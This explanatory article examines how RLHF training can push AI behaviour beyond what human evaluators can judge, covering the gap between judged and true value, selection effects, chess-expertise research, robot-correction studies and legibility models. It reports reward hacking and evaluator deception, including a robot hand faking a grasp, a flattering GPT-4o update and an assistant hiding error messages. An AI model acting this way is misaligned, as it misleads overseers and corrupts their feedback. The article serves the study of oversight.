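# Keeping optimized AI behavior where human evaluators can still judge it

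## What does it mean for an evaluator to be competent?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. Developers use it for goals that are easy to recognize but hard to write down, such as a backflip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula for the same trick, and got a clumsier flip.

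Training an AI system on human judgments can only be as good as the people judging, and people judge well only over a limited range of behavior. Training tends to push the system outside that range because it favors whatever scores highest, and some behavior scores high only because the judge has made a mistake. Keeping the system where people can still judge it is therefore a separate problem, which researchers have studied in areas from robot motion to language models.

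A policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that a system uses to choose its actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that a policy produces in one attempt at a task, such as a robot arm's path across a table or all the commands a coding assistant issues to turn a request into a finished program. The evaluator is the person whose judgment is used to train, select or approve the system.

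Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set up the training loop that language-model developers later adopted:

1. The policy acts and produces trajectories.
2. An evaluator watches two short clips from them and picks the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy toward behavior to which the reward model gives high scores, and the loop starts again.

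The reward model is needed because people are too slow to judge all the experience the policy needs. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison and gave feedback on less than 1% of that experience. The reward model assigns each clip a total reward R and predicts that the evaluator will prefer clip A to clip B with probability exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)). Equal rewards give even odds, and the prediction approaches certainty as the gap between the rewards grows.

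*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three stages of RLHF for language models: training a model to follow instructions, fitting a reward model to human preferences, and optimizing the language model against that reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training in which a program checks the answers.

### True value and judged value

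In one of OpenAI's early experiments, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it ended up between the camera and the object, which only looked like a grasp, and the evaluators approved. The behavior's judged value J (how good the evaluator took it to be) was higher than its true value V (how good it was). Training uses only J, usually through a reward model that adds its own errors.

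Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes cases including a racing-game agent that circles for points instead of finishing the race, and language models that hard-code answers to pass a test. Often the scoring involves no human judgment. When it does, errors in that judgment can make the score flawed. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the updated model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports OpenAI's early assessment that the ratings had probably amplified the problem. Trials with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was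 slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and reversed it within days.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about the gap between V and J. The evaluator sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the trajectory by its expected value under that belief. Compared with a truly optimal policy, a policy that is optimal by J but not by V must lead the evaluator to overestimate it more, give up true value in order to be underestimated less, or do both. The paper compares the second case to a student who spends a whole hour with an adviser going over last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next week's.

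V is not always well defined. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a true reward function may not exist for matters of taste. In practice, someone has to choose a standard, such as what experts would conclude if they had unlimited time.

### The competence region

With V and J in hand, the competence region is the set of trajectories τ for which

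P( |J(τ) − V(τ)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

for a stated evaluator with stated time and tools. Here ε is the largest error one is willing to accept, and δ is how often one will accept a larger one. The probability runs over whatever varies between judgments of this trajectory or of others like it, such as the evaluator's attention or which detail happens to catch the eye. The choice of ε has a direct practical meaning: an evaluator whose errors stay within ε will rank two behaviors correctly whenever their true values differ by more than 2ε.

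The region where evaluators can judge AI behavior depends on both the evaluator and the task, so calling a person "competent" means little without naming the task and the conditions. Metz and colleagues model feedback as depending on the person's knowledge and exhaustion, the interface, and the state of the system being judged. Time also matters a lot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a two-choice question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Even before RLHF, they got 41% to 43% of these verdicts wrong, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The answer key came from groups of three to five readers with no time limit.

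Wen and colleagues also reported that RLHF made evaluators err more often, but this is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), found that the training code had cut most passages too short to contain the answer. They repaired one of the setups, which also meant switching to a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% over training, and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the human study. Their objection concerns the effect of training, so it doesn't change how hard the passages were to judge in three minutes.

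More time does not always help, either. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) separates mistakes due to haste or inattention from tasks that people judge badly even with full information and a long time to think. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of a reader who can see every line of a proof but still cannot tell whether it is correct.

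Evaluator error usually grows gradually as behavior gets stranger or longer, so the region's border depends on where ε and δ are set. A stricter choice of either shrinks the region.

### How behavior leaves the region

Evaluators can misjudge behavior that is unfamiliar to them. In the second game of the Go program AlphaGo's 2016 match against the grandmaster Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a blunder to top players, who only later saw it as brilliant. Their misjudgment did no harm because the rules of Go decide who wins. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with tasks where human judgment supplies the reward. In those tasks, an evaluator baffled by a strategy may be unable to tell whether it is new and good or bad and overrated.

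Behavior can also be unrealistic, which happens when a training method composes clips for the evaluator instead of recording them, or starts the system in random states. Christiano and colleagues noted that in complex simulations the system could never reach a random state. An evaluator rating a car that slides sideways down a road with its wheels straight has to guess about the physics as well as the driving.

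Finally, behavior can be too long or too well hidden to inspect. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI assistant installs software and can suppress the error messages. A user who assumes that a log without errors means success will rate a failed installation with hidden errors above one with visible errors. Length makes the other problems worse, since a longer task gives the system more chances to reach states unfamiliar to people or to tamper with the tools they use for checking. Showing people less doesn't always help. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and their system never learned from human feedback to beat the first level of the game Qbert, possibly because such short clips were confusing.

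### Random error and exploitable error

Evaluators make larger errors outside the region, but the harm an error does in training depends on more than its size. Christiano and colleagues assumed that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time. These random errors affect good and bad behavior alike, and they mostly cancel with enough data. But if an evaluator reliably mistakes a hand in front of an object for a grasp, a policy can learn to cause this error by repeating whatever earned approval.

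In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of random and systematic checking errors on language models learning arithmetic. They started with an automatic checker that was always right and added errors to it. Random errors, at rates of 20% and 50%, mostly just slowed learning. But when they made the checker accept any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation computer code that output an arbitrary number. It ended up answering only 0.6% of problems correctly, compared with 85.6% when trained with the original checker. A checker can cause such a collapse even if it wrongly approves very few answers at the start, because training makes those answers more common.

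Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and also concluded that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Random error can still do harm. In one of the studies, a model collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were wrong. All this evidence concerns automatic checkers, and a person might notice the hundredth "python" where a program would not, though the GPT-4o episode suggests that people miss subtler patterns.

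### An example of selection

Random error also does serious damage when it is much larger for some behaviors than for others. Suppose a developer generates 10,000 candidate behaviors, 9,900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar, and keeps the one that the evaluator rates highest. True value follows the same bell curve in both groups, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so unfamiliar behavior is no better or worse on average. Judgment errors also average 0 in both groups, but their standard deviation is 0.1 for familiar behavior and 3 for unfamiliar behavior. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the familiar candidates lie inside the competence region because the error stays within 0.2 about 95% of the time. The unfamiliar candidates lie far outside it because their error stays within 0.2 only about 5% of the time.

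| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 9,900 | 100 |
| Standard deviation of judgment error | 0.1 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of judged value | 1.005 | 3.16 |
| Judged value of the best-looking candidate | about 3.9 | about 7.9 |
| Share of score variance due to true value | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| True value of that candidate | about 3.8 | about 0.8 |

The highest of 9,900 draws from a standard bell curve lies about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100 about 2.5. Multiplying each by the spread of judged values in its group gives top scores of 3.9 for the familiar candidates and 7.9 for the unfamiliar ones. The expected true value is the top score times the share of the score's variance that comes from true value, a rule that *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives in general form. The developer picks the unfamiliar candidate,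 expecting 7.9, but gets 0.8 on average, while the top familiar candidate would have given 3.8. A familiar candidate would score highest only about once in ten thousand repetitions.

Average accuracy does not reveal this. Judged and true value correlate at 0.95 over the whole pool, which would count as excellent judgment in most settings. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) reaches the same result for statistical models. A model can be accurate on average and still badly overrate the option it ranks first, because optimization favors options where data are sparse and estimates are poor.

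Searching more candidates gives a worse result. With only ten candidates, drawn in the same proportions, the pool would usually contain nothing unfamiliar, and the winner would be worth about 1.5 on average, nearly twice the result of searching 10,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) proves that if errors followed a single bell curve, independent of true value, harder selection would always raise true value. In its experiments, the measure standing in for true value rose and then fell, so the errors must have followed some other pattern. Many tiny errors mixed with a few huge ones is one pattern that would produce this rise and fall.

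An evaluator who knew all this could discount the unfamiliar candidate, since multiplying 7.9 by 0.10 puts it back below the familiar one. But the evaluator would have to know which behaviors are unfamiliar and how large the errors on them are, and evaluators tend to lack that knowledge for the same behaviors they can't judge well. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that such a correction can be trusted only if the evaluator's model includes the true situation as a possibility.

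Scoring a behavior again helps if the evaluator's errors are independent each time, because the winner's next score would average 0.8 and reveal the mistake. If the same behavior produces the same error every time, as with the robot hand seen from one fixed camera, the second score repeats the mistake. Adding judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ, a condition central to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026). This limits the benefit of adding AI judges, since by one estimate in Gupta and Joshi's review, nine leading models together provide the equivalent of about two independent votes.

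### Three possible responses

A developer can keep behavior inside the region that evaluators can judge, which Farquhar and colleagues picture as staying within a spotlight of strategies that experts understand. In the invented case, discarding the 100 unfamiliar candidates loses almost nothing, because the best of them has a true value of only about 2.5. The loss would be large if the unfamiliar group held the equivalent of AlphaGo's 37th move.

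Another response is to give evaluators better tools or more time so that they can judge a wider range of behavior. OpenAI did this with the robot hand by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

The remaining option is a check that does not depend on human judgment of the behavior, such as a program that verifies a mathematical proof line by line. Even such a check leaves something for people to judge. Gupta and Joshi note that the proof checker Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement expresses the intended problem.

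## Does human judgment get worse on unfamiliar behavior?

The case for keeping AI behavior familiar depends on people being worse at judging unfamiliar behavior. Their ratings could become noisier, scattering more widely around the true value, or biased, consistently too high or too low for some kinds of strange behavior. Evaluators could also stay just as confident while their accuracy falls. Collecting more ratings helps only with the noise, and evaluators who don't notice that they are less accurate won't ask for more time or a second opinion.

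A clean test would show the same people familiar and unfamiliar behavior of equal difficulty and compare their judgments with known correct answers. Psychologists who study chess have come close to this. The experiments below on feedback to robots varied other things, such as how often the robot fails, so they provide only indirect evidence about familiarity.

### Chess masters on real and scrambled boards

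The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do, but spend less effort on bad ones. Masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) repeated the memory test with one master, one strong club player and one beginner. From middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage vanished, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on the real positions.

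Chase and Simon's explanation is that a master sees a position as a handful of familiar groups of pieces. Short-term memory holds only about five items, but if each item is a group of four or five pieces, five items cover most of a board. A random board has few such groups. Having seen many positions of the same kind was enough for the master, even if he didn't know the particular game. In another test, he recognized four of nine positions from master games but remembered those hardly better than the other five (83% of pieces against 79%).

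Chase and Simon's result looked cleaner than it was because they tested only three players. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments, and in all but Chase and Simon's, the strongest group remembered more of the random boards than the weakest group. The advantage is small: a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, which ranks chess players by their results, goes with about one extra piece on a random board and about five on a real one. Stronger players have this advantage because they know more patterns, and a few of these turn up by chance even on a random board. Gobet and Simon cite similar losses of advantage among experts in Go, bridge, electronics and computer programming, although in two other studies experts in music and dance still remembered scrambled sequences better than novices did.

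All these results concern memory, and an evaluator can usually replay a clip instead of remembering it. The results apply to judgment only if people use the same stored patterns to decide what is good. Chase and Simon believed that people do, and that a master's good moves come from this first perception of the board, but recall scores alone can't confirm it.

*Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009) covers decisions as well as memory. Expert chess players remembered positions and solved problems, some from the openings they specialized in and some from other openings. Within their specialty, they performed about as well as players whose general skill was one standard deviation higher. They followed a few lines of play deeply in familiar positions, but looked at more lines, and less far ahead, in unfamiliar ones.

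This is the most direct evidence here that unfamiliarity itself makes judgment less accurate, because the experiment varied familiarity while general skill stayed about the same. The experiment doesn't separate noise from bias, and it may understate the problem because the unfamiliar positions were still ordinary chess. But finding a good move is harder than recognizing someone else's, so an evaluator who only has to compare two clips might lose less accuracy.

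Other chess experiments do show a bias toward familiar solutions. Psychologists gave players problems that had both a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. The familiar solution kept even experts from finding the better one, although the strongest players were least affected. An evaluator with the same bias would tend to underrate a new strategy whenever a well-known one was available for comparison.

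### Corrections to a robot

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied people supervising a robot arm as it placed colored shapes into holes of the same color. Participants could grab the arm and redirect it whenever they wanted. Methods that train robots on such corrections usually assume that people step in only when the robot is about to make a mistake, and that they approve of whatever they don't correct.

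Each of the 60 participants watched 64 placements. Half of them supervised a competent robot, which would have succeeded 75% of the time without help, and the other half an incompetent one, which would have succeeded 25% of the time. The researchers also varied how the arm moved:

- Predictable motion took a short, efficient path, as someone who knew the goal would expect.
- Legible motion exaggerated the arm's direction so that an observer could guess the goal early.
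- Illegible motion first headed toward holes that the robot did not intend to use.

Ten people saw each of the six combinations. They believed the robot was learning from them and that their pay depended on its successes, but the researchers had fixed its paths in advance and paid everyone the maximum.

Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the competent robot too much and miss its failures, and to distrust the incompetent one and correct it needlessly. They report the reverse on both counts:

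| Published rate | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Failures as a share of uncorrected placements | 7.1% | 4.1% |

These rates can't all be right. Each person with the incompetent robot saw 48 placements heading for failure and 16 heading for success. Someone who missed 11.3% of the 48 failures would let about five through, alongside at most 16 successes, so failures would make up about a quarter of the uncorrected placements, not 4.1%. The paper's count of 1,411 corrections to the incompetent robot doesn't fit either. If people had missed 11.3% of its 1,440 failures, about 133 of those corrections must have been to placements that would have succeeded, which is 28% of the successes, not 2.0%.

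The numbers fit much better if the first and third rows of the table were swapped. In that case, people missed 7.1% of the competent robot's failures and 4.1% of the incompetent robot's, as Wang and colleagues had predicted. The difference would have been short-lived, because without each person's first eight placements the rates are 4.0% and 3.1%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The swap would also change the practical advice. Wang and colleagues recommend more caution about treating silence as approval when the robot is competent, but with the rows swapped, silence is less reliable for the incompetent robot because it fails more often.

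This problem doesn't affect the needless corrections, which do contradict the prediction. People interfered with almost 10% of the competent robot's good placements, compared with 2% of the incompetent robot's. The rate varied widely from person to person, so a few participants may account for much of it. People also stepped in earlier with the competent robot. When its motion was legible, they did so with an average of 16% of the path left, compared with 4% for the incompetent robot. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and react to the first sign of trouble, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Stepping in earlier also means deciding on less evidence, which might explain some of the needless corrections.

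A robot's track record can therefore bias how people respond to its next movement. Both groups saw the same number of placements, so this is an effect of expectation rather than familiarity. The study's closest evidence on familiarity is that people missed more needed corrections in the first half of the session than in the second. But they were getting used to both the task and the robot, so it is hard to say which helped.

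Legible motion did not significantly improve people's accuracy, and illegible motion did not significantly reduce it. With ten people per combination, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. People may also have decided too late for legibility to matter much. With legible and predictable motion, they waited on average until the arm had covered at least 84% of its path, when they could probably see where it was going however it had started out. Legibility should help more when people have to decide early.

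Wang and colleagues also checked whether people who put more physical effort into a correction made it more precisely, since some learning methods assume a trade-off between the two. The correlation was weak in every group, ranging from 0.01 for the incompetent robot with legible motion to 0.18, so effort is a poor predictor of precision.

Evaluators' expectations may also change as they watch a system learn. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, used recordings of 50 people who had scored AI agents continuously as the agents learned three simple games. They plotted short stretches of play so that similar ones lay close together, and found that neighboring stretches often had very different scores, most clearly in the two games that required longer exploration. They attribute this to evaluators first rewarding an agent for exploring, then marking down the same behavior once they expect the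 agent to pursue the goal. The plots fit this account, but careless scoring could produce much the same pattern. If Ji and Chen are right, people change the standard they apply to a system as they get to know it, whether or not their judgments become more accurate. To address this, Ji and Chen compare only scores that the same person gave within five seconds of each other.

### Good behavior that looks clumsy

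Evaluators can underrate behavior as well as overrate it, as Go experts did with AlphaGo's 37th move. In *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), five volunteers helped train a simulated robot arm to open a window by choosing between pairs of short animations, with a budget of 400 comparisons. Above each animation, the screen showed its total reward under the benchmark's scoring formula, as a guide for close calls. In comparisons like the one the paper illustrates, most of the volunteers still preferred the lower-reward animation. Cao and colleagues explain that high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect to a person watching. They don't report how many comparisons went this way.

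The volunteers may have undervalued good behavior, or they may have noticed something missing from the formula that Cao and colleagues call the true reward. The formula rewards the arm for getting close to the handle and for moving the window toward its open position. It has no term for moving smoothly or directly, and a person working beside the robot might reasonably want both.

The link to unfamiliarity is also an inference, since Cao and colleagues did not vary how familiar the movements were. People can find a movement clumsy because they have seen many like it. Still, an efficient solution that no person would use is likely to look odd, and odd movement can mislead people about a robot's purpose as well as its skill. For example, a robot arm can exaggerate its direction so much that observers think it is heading for neither of two goals.

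Evaluators' mistakes are harder to discover when they underrate a behavior than when they overrate it, because training makes underrated behavior rarer. Overrated behavior becomes more common, so someone may eventually catch the mistake.

The harm an error does also depends on which comparisons it affects. Cao and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators on a button-pressing task, using a method that starts from a rough handwritten reward and learns corrections to it from preferences. When an evaluator erred mainly on clips that were close in value, the robot succeeded 98.5% of the time. Other evaluators erred at random, on easy and hard comparisons alike. The robot succeeded 98.8% of the time when 10% of their answers were wrong, but only 46.0% when 15% were wrong. A standard method without the handwritten reward succeeded 16.0% and 2.3% of the time in those two tests. On familiar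 behavior, people probably make most of their mistakes on close comparisons. If unfamiliar behavior also leads them to get obvious comparisons wrong, even unbiased noise could do serious damage.

### Do evaluators notice when their judgment fails?

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied biased judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters make quick decisions, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through practice and feedback. They also concluded that experts' confidence is not a reliable guide to whether they are right. People skilled in one part of their work can feel just as sure in another part where they have no skill, so an evaluator may not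 feel the doubt that would lead them to ask for more time or skip a comparison.

Kahneman and Klein reviewed research on experts, so applying their conclusions to AI training is an extrapolation. Unfamiliar behavior fails their second condition almost by definition, even if it is regular. Practice at rating it may not help much, because people who pick the better of two clips often never learn whether they chose correctly.

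The chess experiments hint at the opposite. In one that Gobet and Simon describe, masters who had seen a random board for five seconds put an average of only 2.4 pieces on wrong squares. They left most of the pieces off the board instead of guessing, which suggests that they knew how little they had taken in. But anyone who knows chess can see that a random board is random. By contrast, the robot hand that blocked the camera's view of an object appeared to be grasping it normally, and a programmer who misses a defect sees only code that seems fine. It is therefore plausible that people stay confident when they misjudge unfamiliar AI behavior, but this is an inference from research on other kinds of expertise.

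Even when people feel doubt, the way researchers collect feedback can hide it. Cao and colleagues asked their volunteers to avoid ties so that every comparison would produce a decision. When people have to choose, a guess about a confusing clip becomes the same kind of training data as a confident judgment about a familiar one. Ji and Chen instead treated two scores as equal if they differed by less than 5% of the scale.

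## How do observers infer what a robot is doing?

Evaluators may not notice when their judgment fails, so a designer who wants people to be able to judge a robot's behavior needs another way to predict how they will interpret it. Roboticists use observer models, mathematical descriptions of what a person infers from watching an agent. Most of these models cover what people think the robot is trying to do, not how well they think it is doing it. The two are related, because an evaluator who is wrong about the robot's goal may mark down good movement toward its actual goal.

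### Two inferences from one assumption

When people see an action, they infer its goal. For example, someone pouring coffee beans into a grinder probably wants coffee. People also infer actions from a goal they already know, so they expect someone who wants coffee to pour beans into the grinder. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) tied legibility to the inference from action to goal and predictability to the inference from goal to action.

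Dragan and colleagues argued that legibility and predictability often conflict, although roboticists had often treated legibility as a result of predictability. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) gives a fuller account and compares the difference to handwriting. People write carefully so that others can read it, but a friend who opened their diary would expect their usual scrawl.

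Both inferences rest on what psychologists call the principle of rational action, the expectation that an agent will pursue its goal efficiently. Even infants show surprise at actions that make no sense given the agent's goal, and they seem to apply the principle to robots too. Dragan and Srinivasa express efficiency as a cost C(τ) for each trajectory τ, such as its length. C is what the observer expects the robot to minimize, which may differ from what the robot actually minimizes.

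An observer who expects the cheapest path would hardly be astonished by a slightly longer one. The model therefore makes costlier paths exponentially less likely instead of impossible:

P(τ) ∝ exp(−C(τ))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dragan and Srinivasa use exp(−C(τ)) as the predictability score, so the most predictable path is the one that minimizes C(τ).

To infer the goal, the observer reasons backward with Bayes' rule. Suppose the robot has moved from its start S to its current position Q. For each candidate goal G, the model computes what share of all paths from S to G, weighted by their probability, begin with the observed piece. Adding up every possible path is hard, so Dragan and Srinivasa use an approximation that needs only the cheapest ones:

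P(G | S→Q) = (1/Z) · P(G) · exp(−C(S→Q) − C*(Q→G)) / exp(−C*(S→G))

- P(G | S→Q) is the probability the observer gives to goal G after seeing the movement so far.
- P(G) is the probability the observer gave to G beforehand.
- C(S→Q) is the cost of the movement so far.
- C*(Q→G) is the cost-to-go, the lowest possible cost of reaching G from Q.
- C*(S→G) is the lowest possible cost of reaching G from the start.
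- Z is a number that makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

Together, the three costs measure a detour, which is the extra cost of reaching G through Q instead of going there directly. If the goals were equally likely at the start, the observer favors the goal with the smallest detour.

The legibility score then averages the observer's confidence in the robot's real goal, G_R, over the whole movement:

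Legibility(τ) = ∫ P(G_R | S→τ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Here τ(t) is the robot's position at time t, and f(t) is a weight that is larger for earlier moments. A common choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. The score lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the robot makes its goal clear early.

### An example with two goals

Suppose a robot hand starts at (0, 0) and reaches for an object at (3, 4), with another object at (−3, 4). The cost function is path length, and the observer initially considers both objects equally likely targets. Both are 5 units from the start, and the distance covered so far is the same whichever object the hand is reaching for, so the observer's belief depends only on how much closer the hand is to one object than to the other.

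If the hand moves straight toward its object, it reaches (1.5, 2) after 2.5 units. Its object is then 2.50 units away and the other is 4.92 units away, so the probability of the real goal is 1 / (1 + exp(−(4.92 − 2.50))), or about 0.92. If the hand first swings out to (2.4, 0.7), which is also 2.5 units from the start, the distances to the two objects are 3.35 and 6.33, and the probability is about 0.95. But the full path is 2.50 + 3.35 = 5.85 units long instead of 5.00.

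| | Straight path | Path through (2.4, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the real goal after 1 unit | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| After 2.5 units | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| After 4 units | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Legibility score at constant speed | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Length of the whole path | 5.00 | 5.85 |
| Predictability relative to the straight path | 1.00 | 0.43 |

The detour makes the movement more legible and less predictable. It helps only early on, and after about 3.5 units the straight path is just as clear. That would help explain why legible motion made no measurable difference to Wang and colleagues' participants, who decided late.

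The probabilities also depend on how strictly the observer expects efficiency. Many versions of the model multiply the cost by a number β, which is 1 in this example. With β = 2, the halfway probabilities would be 0.992 and 0.997, so the detour would add almost nothing. With β = 0.5, they would be 0.77 and 0.82. A designer who hasn't measured β for the intended observers can rank paths by legibility but can't predict how sure those observers will be.

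### Do people read motion this way?

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the two scores, predictability and legibility, with 432 people recruited online. Participants watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm reaching for one of two objects that were close together. For each of the three, the researchers made one path with a higher predictability score and one with a higher legibility score.

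Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a measure that combined speed and correctness, they averaged 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. Others knew the goal, imagined the movement in advance and then rated how well the video matched. They rated the predictable paths 0.8 points higher than the legible ones on a seven-point scale. Both differences were in the direction the model predicts, but each accounted for only about 2% of the variation in responses.

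The ratings favored the predictable path for the dot and, according to Dragan and Srinivasa, for the human arm. The p-value they print for the arm is 0.28, which would not be significant and may be a misprint for 0.028. For HERB, people found the legible path at least as expected as the direct one. The researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object and got five different answers. One thought HERB's big hand would knock over the other object if it reached straight for the target. Another expected HERB to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above.

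The weak point is the cost C, which represents the designer's guess about how observers expect the robot to move. If that guess is wrong, the formulas can fail even when they correctly describe how people reason from their expectations. People share a sense of how a dot or an arm should move, but not of how an unfamiliar machine should. Evaluators of a new kind of system are more like the people watching the robot HERB, who had no such shared sense to rely on.

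Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, also argue that people's expectations are rarely available as an explicit cost function. They propose estimating these expectations from movements that people demonstrate, then adjusting the estimate toward robot movements that people don't correct. Mistakes people make when correcting robots carry over into the adjusted estimate. Pagliarani and colleagues call both estimates proxies that need testing on new people and situations.

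### Explicable plans

The cheapest way to reach across a table is fairly obvious, but a household robot's plan may involve many different actions and costs that people can't see. To darken a room, for example, a robot could close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. Breaking the bulbs might be cheapest for a robot that has trouble moving around. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, introduced explicability, meaning closeness to the plan an observer expects. Their planner looks for the plan π that minimizes

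cost(π) + α · dist(π, π_H)

where π_H is the plan the person expects, dist measures how far apart the two plans are, and α sets how much that distance matters.

The robot has no direct access to π_H, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the distance from people's reactions. People watch a plan step by step and label each action with the task it seems to serve, or leave it blank if it seems to serve none. The plan's explicability is the share of its actions that have a label. A statistical model trained on these labels predicts the labels for new plans.

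In one test, a robot built towers from blocks that looked alike, although some were heavy and took more effort to lift. Its least-effort plan sometimes used extra moves to avoid lifting a heavy block, which looked pointless to people who didn't know the weights. Thirteen people labeled videos of eight tasks. They found a purpose for 97% of the actions in the explicable plans, which were chosen to be easier to follow, and 78% in the least-effort plans. They rated the explicable plans 9.7 out of 10 for comprehensibility and the least-effort plans 6.9. The researchers had picked tasks where the least-effort plan was likely to confuse people, so the usual gap would be smaller. In a separate simulation with a rover, explicable plans took about 6.5% more steps on average.

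*Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) represents a person's model of the robot explicitly and uses it to compute the plans that person would expect. It then compares the robot's plans with the expected ones by their actions, how one action makes the next possible, and the states they pass through. A statistical model learned how these differences relate to the scores people gave the plans. For a simulated self-driving car, ten people rated the explicable plan above the most efficient one in all 13 test problems. In six of these problems, the explicable plan was just as efficient. For instance, turning on the indicator before a lane change is as efficient as turning it on afterward.

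A delivery robot's most efficient plan was to carry a drink and an electronic device on the same tray, but people expected separate trips because the drink might spill. The explicable plan was less efficient but probably better, because people's expectations reflected a risk that the robot's planning objective left out. In the block-tower task, people didn't know about the weights, so the robot did extra work to match a mistaken expectation.

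Kulkarni and colleagues point out that roboticists who study motion use "predictability" to mean much the same thing as explicability. Planning researchers often use the word more narrowly. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a plan becomes more predictable as its opening actions leave fewer ways to finish it. A plan can therefore be explicable but not predictable in this narrower sense if the robot's actions so far fit several plans that the observer would accept.

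### The "unknown" explanation

The goal formula assumes that the observer is certain the robot wants one of the listed goals. If the hand in the two-goal example moves 10 units sideways to (10, 0), it is 8.1 units from the object it is reaching for and 13.6 from the other. The formula then gives the real goal a probability of 0.996, although this is not a sensible way to reach for the object. The detour doesn't lower the real goal's probability because it would be an even larger detour for the other goal.

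*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) adds the possibility that the observer doesn't know what the robot is doing at all. The observer considers several models of the robot's goals and abilities, plus an "unknown" model, M⁰, in which the robot acts at random, so every behavior is equally likely. The observer initially gives M⁰ a low probability and turns to it when no other model fits the robot's behavior.

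In this account, a behavior's explicability is the total probability that the observer assigns to all models except M⁰. Its legibility is the part of that probability assigned to models that have the robot's real goal. Legibility therefore can't be higher than explicability, so inexplicable behavior must also be illegible.

Suppose we add such an explanation to the two-goal example and always give it 1% of the weight that a goal gets when the hand heads straight for that goal. At (10, 0), the probability of the real goal then falls from 0.996 to about 0.0002, and the observer is almost certain that the hand is doing something else. The mild detour through (2.4, 0.7) still works, since the probability there is 0.93, compared with 0.91 halfway along the straight path. Dragan and Srinivasa deal with the same problem by limiting how unpredictable a legible path may become.

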